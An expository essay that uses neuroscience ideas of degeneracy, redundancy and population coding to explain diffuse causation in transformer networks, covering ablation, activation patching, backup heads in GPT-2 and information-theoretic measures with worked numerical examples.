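# Degeneracy and population coding in neuroscience as precedents for explaining diffuse causation in artificial networks

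## How a part can matter without being needed

In diffuse causation, an output depends jointly on many components, each of which has a small or undetectable effect alone. Brains often work this way. An animal can lose a neuron, and sometimes a good deal of tissue, and still behave as before. Neuroscientists have studied such systems for about a century and have several terms for what they found. "Mass action" is the claim that the amount of damaged tissue matters more than its location. "Population coding" is the representation of one quantity by the joint activity of many neurons, and "degeneracy" is the capacity of structurally different elements to produce the same output.

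Artificial neural networks pose the same difficulty for mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computations behind a network's capabilities. Training produces these capabilities without anyone designing them or needing to know how they work. So researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. They usually do this by interfering with a part and watching the output, but the result is hard to interpret when the output stays the same.

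### Removing a part, or swapping its activity

A lesion is the damage or removal of part of a brain by disease, accident or an experimenter. If a rat could run a maze before the lesion but not after, the lost tissue presumably contributed to that ability. Ablation is the equivalent in an artificial network. The researcher overwrites a component's activity during a run and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. Unlike a surgeon, the researcher can undo the damage at once and repeat the experiment on the same input for every other component.

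The network here is usually a transformer, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a small sub-network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Every head and every MLP reads the current list and adds its output to it, so the list is a running sum of the components' contributions, called the residual stream. At the end, a fixed linear map converts this sum into one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The token with the highest score is the model's top answer.

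The margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. The network computes the logits from the sum of its components' outputs, so each component raises or lowers the margin by some amount. The margin is only roughly the sum of these amounts, because the network rescales the summed outputs before converting them to logits. Later components also take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing an early head can change the contributions of later heads.

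Engineers built the heads and MLPs, but the computation need not divide along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and heads respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and that some representations may span several layers. Whether causation looks diffuse therefore depends on how the network is divided into parts. A cause that looks scattered across heads might look compact under a better decomposition.

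Overwriting a component also requires a replacement value. The simplest choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the component. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its activity on a different input, and "optimal" ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

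Resample ablation is one form of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves every component's activity. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one component's activity with its saved Louvre activity, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". A sweep repeats this for each component. Because the prompts share their grammar and topic, the sweep picks out components that respond to which landmark is named, rather than those that only handle English sentences or locations in general.

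Patching can be done in two directions. Noising puts activity from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary to keep the right answer. Denoising puts clean activity into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C is active if A or B is active. Noising only one of A and B does nothing, because the other still activates C, but denoising either one restores the output. If C instead requires both A and B, noising either one breaks the output, and denoising only one does not restore it.

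### What counts as a cause

All these procedures rely on the interventionist account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some change to X changes Y when other factors are held fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the conditions that James Woodward and others place on the change to X, which they call an intervention. The intervention must completely determine X, overriding its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when the act of giving a pill cheers the patient up. It must not be caused by anything that influences Y by another route, and it must not change Y's other causes, except those on the path from X to Y.

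The size of the effect is then the difference between Y under one setting of X and Y under another, in a stated background (the state of everything else). The background has to be stated because, when causes combine non-linearly, the same change to X can have a large effect against one background and none against another.

In a network, the dependence on background can be measured. Noising tests a component while the rest of the network processes the clean prompt, and denoising tests it while the rest processes the corrupted one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the two results differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The term is zero when the contributions of the component and the rest of the network add, but it can be large. On one language task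 in GPT-2 medium, the rankings of attention heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of only 0.15.

### Three ways for a single removal to change little

A part can cause an effect without being needed for it when a backup would otherwise have produced the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two gunmen. The first shoots and kills the victim, and the second doesn't shoot but would have if the first hadn't. The first gunman caused the death, even though the death doesn't depend on his shot in the ordinary counterfactual sense. Interventionists reveal the dependence by holding the second gunman to what he actually did, which was not shoot, and varying whether the first one shoots. The victim then dies only if the first gunman shoots. A geneticist who suspects a backup gene does the same thing by keeping the backup inactive while switching the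 main gene on and off.

GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, has a well-documented set of backup heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary", and three heads called name movers help write that name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin in favour of "Mary" by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss within the same run of the network. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

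The remedy from the gunman case also works here. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) first measured effects by noising and got 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. They then averaged over runs that pinned various downstream heads to their original values, so that those heads could not respond to the damage. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' effect fell to 0.60.

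In other cases, more causes are present than the outcome needs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If an experimenter holds Billy's actual behaviour fixed, he throws, and the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. Her throw makes a difference only if the experimenter stops Billy from throwing. The interventionist account can allow for that, but the experimenter has to know about Billy to test it.

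In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons feed a third. Either alone drives the third nearly to its maximum, and both together drive it barely further, so a search that silences one neuron at a time finds almost no effect. However, Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model, and that when several causes in a network push towards the same effect, their contributions usually add.

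The remaining case is many small additive effects. Each component shifts the margin by a small amount, and removing it takes away that amount. No component is on standby, and none would suffice alone. Under the interventionist definition, every one of them is a cause. But identifying a head as a cause of the answer is then less useful, because the same is true of dozens or hundreds of heads and explains very little.

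Removing several parts together helps to tell the cases apart. With additive pushes, the damage equals the sum of the damage from removing each part alone. With spare parts or surplus votes, it exceeds that sum. To tell a spare part from a surplus vote, researchers can remove one part and measure the activity of those that remain. A spare part changes its activity when the main part is removed, whereas a surplus vote's activity stays the same.

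### A hundred components

Suppose a network has a hundred components that affect its choice between answers A and B. Sixty of them each push the margin towards A by 0.1, and the other forty each push it towards B by 0.1. The margin is 60 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.1 = 2.0, so the network answers A. No component responds to the loss of another, so removing k of the sixty leaves a margin of 2.0 − 0.1k. The last column shows the results of the standard conversion from logits to probabilities, assuming A and B are the only options.

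| Supporters of A removed | Margin | Answer | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | A | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.9 | A | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.0 | A | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 21 | −0.1 | B | 0.48 |

If an experimenter removes each of the sixty supporters in turn and records only the chosen answer, they will see "A" every time and may conclude that none of the supporters matters. Removing any set of up to nineteen gives the same result. Yet removing any 21 flips the answer, and there are about eight quadrillion ways to choose them. Random damage is even less informative. Removing fifty of the hundred at random takes out both supporters and opponents, leaves an average margin of 1.0, and preserves the answer in more than nineteen draws out of twenty.

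An experimenter who records the margin can learn the complete causal structure of this network from the hundred single removals alone. Sixty of them lower the margin by 0.1 and forty raise it by 0.1. The example therefore counts as surplus votes if one measures the answer, which has more support than it needs, and as small additive pushes if one measures the margin, which every removal changes.

A yes-or-no measure can also overstate a component's importance. After twenty supporters have gone, removing any one of the remaining forty tips the answer to B, so that component looks decisive even though it does exactly what the others do. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors. They write that many components usually contribute to a model's performance "with no single decisive contributor", so they advise continuous measures and trust the logit difference most. *Towards Best Practices of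 Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) makes the same recommendation. Probability is continuous but can still distort a component's effect, because the same push of 0.1 changes the probability by about one percentage point at a margin of 2.0 and two and a half points at a tie.

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, states the general rule for additive networks of this kind. Removing a set of components flips the answer exactly when their combined contribution exceeds the margin. The paper also proves that patching and ablation can give opposite results for the same component. In the smallest example, two components each contribute −0.5 on one prompt, for a margin of −1, and +1 on another, for a margin of 2. Ablating either component on the first prompt leaves a margin of −0.5, so the answer doesn't change. Patching in either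 one's activity from the second prompt gives a margin of +1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the answer flips. Either component is therefore enough to change the answer, but neither is needed to keep it, even though no backup has switched on. The results differ because ablation removes a component's current contribution, here 0.5 in size, while patching changes it by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, here 1.5.

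The proof assumes that removing one component doesn't change the others, but in real transformers it does whenever a later component uses the output of the one removed. Khemais measured this effect across 39 ablations of small transformers trained on an artificial task. The more the components interacted, the worse the additive model predicted the damaged network's behavior (a rank correlation of −0.83). So the hundred-component network is a fair model of some trained networks but a poor model of others, including GPT-2's name movers.

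Neuroscientists encountered the same problems long before transformers existed. They made lesions after which nothing seemed to change, and recorded single neurons whose activity predicted little about what the animal would do. They also had far worse access to nervous systems than interpretability researchers have to language models. How did they deal with these problems, and does their approach help with artificial networks?

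## Degeneracy and how it differs from redundancy

Two copies of a house key are redundant because they are interchangeable. A key and a keypad that open the same door are degenerate because they differ in structure but produce the same result. A power cut disables the keypad but not the key, whereas changing the lock makes both copies of the key useless.

Losing one part may change nothing in either a degenerate or a redundant system, so an experimenter who sees no effect can't tell the two apart from that result alone. Biologists worked out the difference over several decades, and much of that work had little to do with brains.

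### From the genetic code to the brain

The term "degeneracy" comes from atomic physics. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, gives the example of the hydrogen atom, whose 2s and 2p orbitals have the same energy but place the electron in differently shaped regions. An electric or magnetic field removes this degeneracy.

The genetic code is the classic example of degeneracy in biology. Cells read genes in three-letter words called codons, and there are 64 codons but only twenty amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one. UUA and CUU both stand for leucine, for instance, but they aren't fully interchangeable. A one-letter change can turn UUA into UAA, which ends the protein early, while no one-letter change to CUU does that.

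Gerald Edelman carried the idea from immunology into neuroscience. The immune system makes antibodies of many structures, several of which can bind the same foreign molecule. Edelman thought that brains work similarly, by selecting among varied groups of neurons. In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) generalized the concept, arguing that structurally different elements with the same function occur at every level from genes to populations. They also claimed that natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it. Roughly, selection needs variants that work well enough to survive, and it keeps whatever works, regardless of its structure.

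According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Edelman applied degeneracy to 22 phenomena, ranging from the genetic code to the architecture of the brain and human communication. A concept this broad needs a strict test, or almost everything in biology will count as degenerate.

### Changing the conditions

The definition suggests that if two parts produce the same output but differ in structure, some change of conditions should make their outputs differ. Powell and colleagues tested this in crabs in 2021, and *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) uses their test as one of its central examples.

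Crabs grind food with teeth inside the stomach, and a small group of neurons produces the chewing rhythm. An experimenter can start the rhythm by stimulating a neuron that projects into the circuit, or by applying a peptide. The two methods produce comparable rhythms through different neurons and mechanisms.

Powell and colleagues disturbed both rhythms with the same hormone, and the rhythms responded differently. Using a dynamic clamp, which adds or removes an artificial electrical conductance in a living neuron, they found that the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. Since the same disturbance had produced different results, the mechanisms behind the two rhythms had to differ. But when the team disturbed the rhythms with input from a sensory neuron that detects the body's own movement, both changed in similar ways.

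Paclet and Duprat conclude that the two circuits are degenerate with respect to the hormone and redundant with respect to the sensory input. In their view, degeneracy is a relation among a system, an output and a perturbation. This relative approach works well for degeneracy but less well for redundancy, which they define elsewhere in the paper as equivalence in every context. A single perturbation that affects two parts differently proves that they aren't interchangeable, but one that affects them in the same way is weaker evidence that they are, because another perturbation might still reveal a difference.

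The same asymmetry applies to lesions and ablations. If an experimenter removes a part and the function survives, the rest of the system was enough under those conditions. To learn whether the rest contains a copy of the missing part or something different that does the same job, the experimenter also has to vary the conditions.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) quantified both properties using mutual information (MI), the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a fair coin toss decides the output, learning how the coin landed removes one bit of uncertainty about the output.

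Redundancy, R, is the information that each element shares with the output, added up over all elements, minus the information that the whole system shares with it:

R = Σ MI(single element; output) − MI(whole system; output)

If the elements contribute separately, the sum equals the whole and R is zero. If several elements carry the same information, the sum includes it several times and R is positive.

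Degeneracy, D, takes in groups of every size. For a system of n elements,

D = Σₖ [mean MI(subset of k elements; output) − (k/n) × MI(whole system; output)]

where k runs from 1 to n. The first term in the brackets is the average information in all subsets of size k. The second is what a subset of that size would carry if information grew in proportion to the number of elements, so that half the elements carried half the information. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, picture D as an area on a graph. It lies between the curve of average information against subset size and a straight line that rises from zero to the information in the whole system.

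A small example shows what the two numbers measure. Let a, b and c be independent random bits. Each of three elements holds one or two of these bits, and the output contains every bit that any element holds.

| Bits held by the three elements | Sum over single elements | Whole system | R | Average information for k = 1, 2, 3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
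| {a,b}, {a,b}, {a,b} | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,a} | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 2 |

For the overlapping elements in the last row, a subset of one carries 2 bits where proportional growth would give 1, and a subset of two carries 3 bits where it would give 2. The full set always contributes zero, so D is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. For the copies, D is also 2 (4/3 + 2/3 + 0).

So exact copies get the same D as elements that overlap only in part. In fact, copies that hold h bits each always score h(n − 1)/2, and no system with h bits in total can score higher, because no subset can carry more information than the whole. Yet Paclet and Duprat write that a fully redundant system isn't degenerate, because the two terms of the formula cancel. They first rewrite D as a comparison between the redundancy of the whole system and that of its subsets:

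D = Σₖ [(k/n) × R(whole system) − mean R(subset of k elements)]

The rewriting is correct, but the cancellation doesn't follow. A single element can't overlap with itself, so its R is zero, and at k = 1 there is nothing to subtract from the first term.

Tononi and colleagues make the weaker claim that degeneracy is low in redundant systems. The table doesn't support even that, but larger systems come closer to supporting it. In a system of six elements with two bits each, D is 5 if all six hold the same two bits and 7 if each holds a different pair drawn from four bits. The claim can't mean that copies have zero degeneracy, so it is best read as a comparison between systems.

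Looking at the whole curve is safer than looking at D alone. For the copies, the curve is flat from the start because once one element is known, the others add no information. For the overlapping elements, it rises from 2 to 3 bits, so each element adds some information to another.

R can also be zero when elements are redundant because, as Paclet and Duprat note, it measures redundancy minus synergy. Synergy is information that appears only when elements are taken together. Suppose two elements both hold bit a, one also holds bit x, the other also holds bit y, and the output shows a and whether x equals y. Each element alone gives one bit about the output, which is a, and both together give two. R is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, the same as for two independent elements, even though both elements hold a.

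### Why the noise is there

The table leaves out one feature of the 1999 method. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't indicate which of two things affects the other. Paclet and Duprat use the spinal cord as an example. Its neurons drive the muscles, movement feeds back to the same neurons, and commands from the brain influence both. Any of these routes can produce the same mutual information between neurons and movement.

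Tononi and colleagues intervene on the system rather than just observe it. They inject random noise into one subset of elements at a time and measure how much of it reaches the output. The noise comes from outside the system and is uncorrelated across elements, so any trace of it in the output must have come through the perturbed subset.

When noise is injected, each element receives different noise, so no two elements hold the same bits, and copies are alike only in their effect on the output. Suppose three such copies add their activity into a single output, and the injected noise is as strong as the background noise. If all the noise is Gaussian, perturbing k elements gives ½ log₂(1 + k) bits of information about the output. That is 0.50 bits for one element, 0.79 for two and 1.00 for three, so R is 0.50 and D is 0.29, which is still above zero even though the elements are copies.

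The result depends on how strong the noise is. If the noise is very weak, information grows almost in proportion to the number of perturbed elements, and R and D both approach zero. The network of a hundred additive components in the previous section would score close to zero on both measures if a researcher took its margin as the output and perturbed the components gently, even though its causation is highly diffuse. Diffuse causation and degeneracy are therefore separate properties, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

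Kocaoglu and Alexander found another complication when they computed D for networks of ten on-off nodes, a standard model of how genes regulate each other. In networks without randomness, cutting connections appeared to increase degeneracy. They suspected that isolated nodes caused this, because such a node stays in one state. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at each step, the completely disconnected networks had the lowest degeneracy, as they should. The measure seems to work only if every part of the system varies.

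They also describe a system as highly degenerate with respect to a subset if disturbing that subset leaves the output unaffected. The formula implies the opposite, because noise that never reaches the output adds no information, which lowers D. A high D means that small groups of elements have a lot of influence on the output for their size. It does not measure whether the output would survive the loss of one of those groups, which can only be tested by removing the group.

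Tononi and colleagues also connected degeneracy with complexity, which in their sense is high when the parts of a system are both specialized and well integrated. The review *Degeneracy* reports that in their simulations, raising the degeneracy of a neural network model always raised its complexity. Complexity was low when neurons fired either independently or nearly in unison.

Other fields have since given the word different formal definitions. *Quantifying emergent complexity* defines degeneracy as 1 − H(E)/log₂(n), where H(E) is the entropy, or spread, of a system's effects and n is the number of its possible states. This reaches its maximum of one when every cause leads to the same effect, and is zero when every cause has its own effect. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* treats the brain as a Bayesian observer and defines degeneracy as the uncertainty left in the observer's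 beliefs after it has seen the outcome. Neither measure is comparable with Tononi's D, although all three are called degeneracy.

### What counts as structure, and what counts as output

Even with the measures settled, someone has to decide what the elements are and what they are supposed to produce. *The brain's best kept secret is its degenerate structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two concepts with five neurons, four of which send signals to the fifth. In one version, each input alone is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire, and the inputs count as redundant. In the other, the inputs have different strengths and none is strong enough alone, so only certain combinations make the neuron fire. Those combinations count as degenerate.

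Suppose the fifth neuron fires when its total input reaches 1. In the redundant version, each of the four neurons supplies 1.2. In the degenerate version, they supply 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the smallest combinations that reach 1 are 0.6 + 0.5, 0.6 + 0.4 and 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3. In both versions, when all four neurons are active, silencing any one of them still leaves enough input for the fifth to fire.

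If the threshold is raised to 1.25, the neuron in the redundant version still fires when any one input is silenced. In the degenerate version, it stops firing when the 0.6 input is silenced, because the remaining inputs total only 1.2, but it still fires when any one of the other three is silenced. The single-lesion experiment therefore distinguishes the two versions at the new threshold, although it gave identical results at the old one.

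Paclet and Duprat object that the four input neurons are the same cells in both versions and differ only in the strength of their connections. The second version therefore counts as degenerate only if structure includes connection strength. If structure means the cell body alone, the second version is redundant too. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to classify systems by anatomy. The attention heads in a transformer layer typically share one design and differ only in their weights, so under the narrower definition every pair of them would be structurally identical. But the objection doesn't affect the result of the experiment, because raising the threshold separates the inputs whatever they are called. Tononi's measures also avoid the problem, since they compare elements by their effects on the output instead of by how they are built.

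The choice of output is harder to avoid. Two settings of the spinal cord that bend the elbow by 43 and 47 degrees do the same thing if the output is "a bend of about 45 degrees", but different things if the output is the exact timing of the motor neurons' activity. Paclet and Duprat give a fuller example from a model by Cattaert and colleagues (2026), in which 12 spinal neurons control an elbow with two muscles. When Cattaert and colleagues removed the feedback from the sensors that measure muscle tension, the model could still make smooth movements but could no longer produce the three-part burst of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements. Whether tension feedback was necessary therefore depended on the output chosen. Removing the feedback from the sensors of muscle length abolished valid movements altogether, so that pathway was necessary for either output.

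In the hundred-component network, the causes look different depending on whether we measure the chosen answer or the margin, even though both are read from the same output units. This suggests that the question of what counts as the output does arise for artificial networks, though Paclet and Duprat think it barely does because the output units are already identified.

### Different systems with the same behavior

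Biologists also use "degeneracy" when separate systems reach the same performance with different internal parameters. It helps to call this solution degeneracy, because it is a property of a set of networks, whereas the degeneracy and redundancy compared so far are properties of a single network.

Solution degeneracy across networks doesn't imply degeneracy within each network, or vice versa. Fifty networks could all solve a task, each through a single critical neuron, with the neurons wired differently in each network. The set would show solution degeneracy, but each network would have a concentrated cause and no backup. Conversely, fifty identical networks could each contain several different mechanisms for the same output.

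The best-known evidence for solution degeneracy in neuroscience comes from the pyloric rhythm, another rhythm in the crustacean stomach. The circuit that produces it consists of a pacemaker group and two other types of neuron, linked mostly by inhibitory synapses. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about twenty million versions of this circuit. According to Paclet and Duprat, Prinz et al. independently varied seven synaptic strengths and the internal properties of the three types of neuron, then scored each version against fifteen criteria taken from recordings of real animals.

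About two percent met all fifteen, giving some 400,000 working circuits. A connection could be a hundred times stronger in one working circuit than in another, but one synapse was consistently weak in the circuits that worked.

Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under one set of conditions, so the study shows that many solutions exist but not how they differ when conditions change. Experiments on living animals suggest that they do differ. Bernard cites work by Haddad and Marder (2018) in which the rhythm stayed stable as temperature rose in some animals but not in others.

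Bernard also suggests that solution degeneracy could protect an individual. If one circuit lost a particular ion channel, it might move to the parameters of another working circuit that doesn't rely on that channel. This is possible, but the damaged circuit would need some process that can carry it from one solution to the other, and the simulations don't test for one.

### When the average describes nobody

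Solution degeneracy is a problem for one of the most common procedures in neuroscience, measuring something in many animals and averaging the results. Bernard points out that averaging makes sense if every animal follows the same rule, y = f(x), and measurements differ only because of error. If each animal i has its own parameters, the rule is y = fᵢ(x), and the average may not describe any animal.

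His simplest illustration is an imprecise machine that looks for a number whose square is 4. It returns values such as 2.01, 1.99 and −2.08. Averaging many such answers gives a number close to 0, which is wrong because the answers cluster around two solutions, 2 and −2.

The same thing can happen with a drug or a lesion. Two model circuits from Prinz and colleagues produce almost the same rhythm with different amounts of one potassium current. Bernard asks what would happen if researchers blocked this current in many animals. The block might weaken the rhythm by 40 percent in half of them and have no effect in the rest. The researchers would then report an average reduction of 20 percent, though no animal showed a reduction of that size.

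Comparing group averages can mislead too. Suppose three variables describe a brain, and all brains with normal vision lie on the surface of a sphere. Healthy volunteers happen to cluster near the north pole and people with epilepsy near the south pole. The two averages differ greatly, although everyone in both groups sees normally. The average of both groups combined is near the center of the sphere, where no brain has normal vision.

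Bernard accepts that some components, such as the proteins that make up ribosomes, are indispensable, and for those an average over individuals still describes the individuals. But researchers can't know in advance which components these are, so they have to look at how the results are distributed across individuals, and ideally make several measurements on each individual.

### Many training runs on one task

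Researchers face the same issue when they generalize from one artificial network to others. Two networks trained from different random initial weights can perform equally well and still differ internally. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how much such networks differ and why.

They trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which can remember earlier inputs because they feed their own previous state back in at every step. The networks learned one of four tasks, which included comparing two pulses separated by a delay and tracking position from speed and direction. In the basic setup, fifty networks of 128 units learned each task from different starting weights. Training stopped once a network reached a fixed, low level of error, so the networks in each comparison performed about equally well.

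Huang and colleagues then compared the networks at three levels. For behavior, they doubled the length of the delay or of the whole trial and measured how much the networks' errors varied. Like the crab experiment, this tested whether systems that perform alike under familiar conditions differ under new ones. For dynamics, they fitted a rule that predicts each network's next state from its current one, then compared every pair of rules. For weights, they renumbered the units to make the networks' tables of connection strengths match as closely as possible, then measured the distance between the tables.

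Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. This held when the researchers made the tasks harder by adding input and output channels and, in the pulse task, by lengthening the delay or adding a second objective. These networks also behaved more alike in the doubled trials. Larger networks and training penalties on network structure reduced the differences in behavior, dynamics and weights.

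The results for dynamics and behavior agree with Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle, which holds that a harder task leaves fewer ways to solve it. Weights, however, differ more between networks when the task is harder. Huang and colleagues suggest this happens because harder tasks move networks further from their random starting points.

This is fairly encouraging for interpretability, because a description of how a network's state evolves may hold for other networks trained on the same task, even when a description of its individual connections doesn't. But the networks were tiny compared with language models, and the study compared whole networks, so it doesn't show whether any one network contained copies or alternative mechanisms.

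### Degenerate parameters

Learning theorists use "degeneracy" in another sense. A network's parameters are degenerate if they can change in some direction without changing the function the network computes. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, relates the degree of degeneracy to how well a model generalizes from its training data.

In a network with one hidden neuron that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, only the product of the weights affects the output, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. The parameters are degenerate, but the mechanism is not, because a single neuron computes the entire output and removing it reduces that output to zero.

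Confusing the two senses can also distort comparisons between networks. The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues use the tanh activation function, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. The weight comparison corrects for how the units are numbered but not for these sign changes, so it can give a large distance between two networks that compute the same thing in the same way. Some of the variation they found in weights may come from such sign changes. Their comparison of dynamics avoids this problem because it corrects for rotations and reflections before measuring differences.

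## Population codes: many neurons voting on one quantity

Tononi's measures quantify how much the elements of a system share, but they don't specify how the elements' activity combines into an output. Neuroscientists have proposed an exact rule for one such output, the direction in which a monkey reaches. The rule comes from recordings in the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement, where single neurons rarely respond to only one direction.

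### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, recorded neurons in two rhesus monkeys while the animals reached from a central point to eight targets around it. They analyzed 475 neurons whose firing depended on direction. Each neuron fired fastest for one "preferred" direction and progressively more slowly for directions further away. A graph of a neuron's firing rate against direction is its tuning curve, and here the curves were roughly cosines:

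dᵢ(M) = bᵢ + kᵢ cos θᵢ

During a movement in direction M, neuron i fires at the rate dᵢ(M) = bᵢ + kᵢ cos θᵢ, where bᵢ is its baseline rate, kᵢ is its amplitude, and θᵢ is the angle between M and the neuron's preferred direction, Cᵢ. Because cosine tuning is broad, many neurons change their firing during any one reach. A single neuron's rate is also ambiguous, because it is the same for every movement at the same angle from the preferred direction.

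Georgopoulos and colleagues, who had published preliminary findings in 1986, resolved the ambiguity by combining the neurons. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, and the length of the arrow is the change in the neuron's firing from its baseline. If the rate falls below the baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

P(M) = Σᵢ wᵢ(M) Cᵢ, where wᵢ(M) = dᵢ(M) − bᵢ

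On average, this vector pointed within 15 degrees of the actual movement. In one example, it pointed the right way 160 milliseconds before the arm moved.

The paper includes a proof that the sum points exactly in the direction of movement if tuning is symmetric around each preferred direction, preferred directions cover all of space evenly, and baselines and amplitudes don't depend on preferred direction. Under these conditions the baselines cancel, so subtracting them makes no difference. But in the real sample, arrows proportional to raw firing rates gave an average error of 34 degrees, and subtracting each neuron's mean rate reduced this to 16.

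### Losing one neuron from the sum

Suppose eight neurons have preferred directions 45 degrees apart, each has an amplitude of 10 spikes per second, and the arm moves toward 0 degrees. The neuron that prefers 0 degrees fires 10 spikes per second above its baseline, the one that prefers 45 degrees fires 7.1 above (10 × cos 45°), and the one that prefers 180 degrees fires 10 below. The eight neurons' vectors add up to a vector of length 40 that points at 0 degrees. The table shows the vector that remains when one neuron is removed.

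| Preferred direction of the lost neuron | Its change in firing | Direction of the remaining vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° or 180° | +10 or −10 | 0° | 30 |
| 45° or 225° | +7.1 or −7.1 | −8.1° | 35.4 |
| 90° or 270° | 0 | 0° | 40 |
| 135° or 315° | −7.1 or +7.1 | +8.1° | 35.4 |

Losing the most active neuron leaves the estimated direction unchanged, because its arrow points where the arm is going. Losing the 90-degree neuron changes nothing for this movement, but it would turn the estimate by 8 degrees if the arm moved towards 45 degrees. An experimenter who tested only one movement would therefore miss half of the neurons.

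With ten neurons for each direction, the full vector has length 400, and losing one 45-degree neuron turns it by only 0.7 degrees. An error that small would be undetectable among the population vector's ordinary errors.

These figures assume that the lost neuron drops out of the sum. But a downstream circuit might keep subtracting the neuron's baseline after it falls silent. If that baseline is 20 spikes per second, the silent 45-degree neuron contributes an arrow of length 20 pointing away from 45 degrees, and the estimate from the eight neurons turns by 43 degrees instead of 8. Interpretability researchers face the same issue when choosing between mean and zero ablation.

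Georgopoulos and colleagues estimated the effect of cell loss by drawing random samples of 10 to 475 neurons and computing the population vector from each. The vector's direction varied little between samples of at least about 150 neurons, but the variation rose quickly in smaller samples. They concluded that the code is "relatively immune to cell loss". Since they left neurons out of the calculation without removing any from a monkey, the result shows only that the remaining neurons carry enough information to recover the direction. Whether the arm would still move in that direction depends on how the rest of the nervous system uses those neurons.

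### Silencing part of an eye-movement map

Experiments on eye movements came closer to answering that question. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, helps control saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one target to another. It contains a map in which each site corresponds to a saccade of a certain direction and size. Before a saccade, a whole patch of the map becomes active, including many neurons that fire most strongly before a slightly different saccade from the one the animal makes.

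The brain might turn activity in the patch into one movement by following the most active site, adding up the contributions of all the active sites, or averaging them, with more weight for more active sites. In an undamaged map, all of these rules can produce the same saccade. Lee, Rohrer and Sparks (1988), in *Population coding of saccadic eye movements by neurons in the superior colliculus*, distinguished between these rules by temporarily silencing a small part of the map with a local anesthetic.

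A simplified map shows why this works. Suppose its sites are 2 degrees apart, and each target activates its own site with strength 2 and the two neighboring sites with strength 1 each. Suppose also that the adding rule divides its total by 4, so it gives the right saccade when the map is intact. The experimenter silences the site for 10-degree saccades.

| Target | Most active site | Sum | Average |
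|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 8° | 5.5° | 7.3° |
| 10° | 8° or 12° | 5.0° | 10.0° |
| 12° | 12° | 9.5° | 12.7° |

Lee and colleagues found the pattern in the last column. Saccades to the target at the center of the silenced region stayed accurate but were slower. Saccades to other targets landed too far from the silenced region's preferred point, so the eyes overshot targets beyond it and fell short of nearer ones. McIlwain's review of research on the colliculus likewise found that such inactivation shifts saccades in a way that fits distributed coding.

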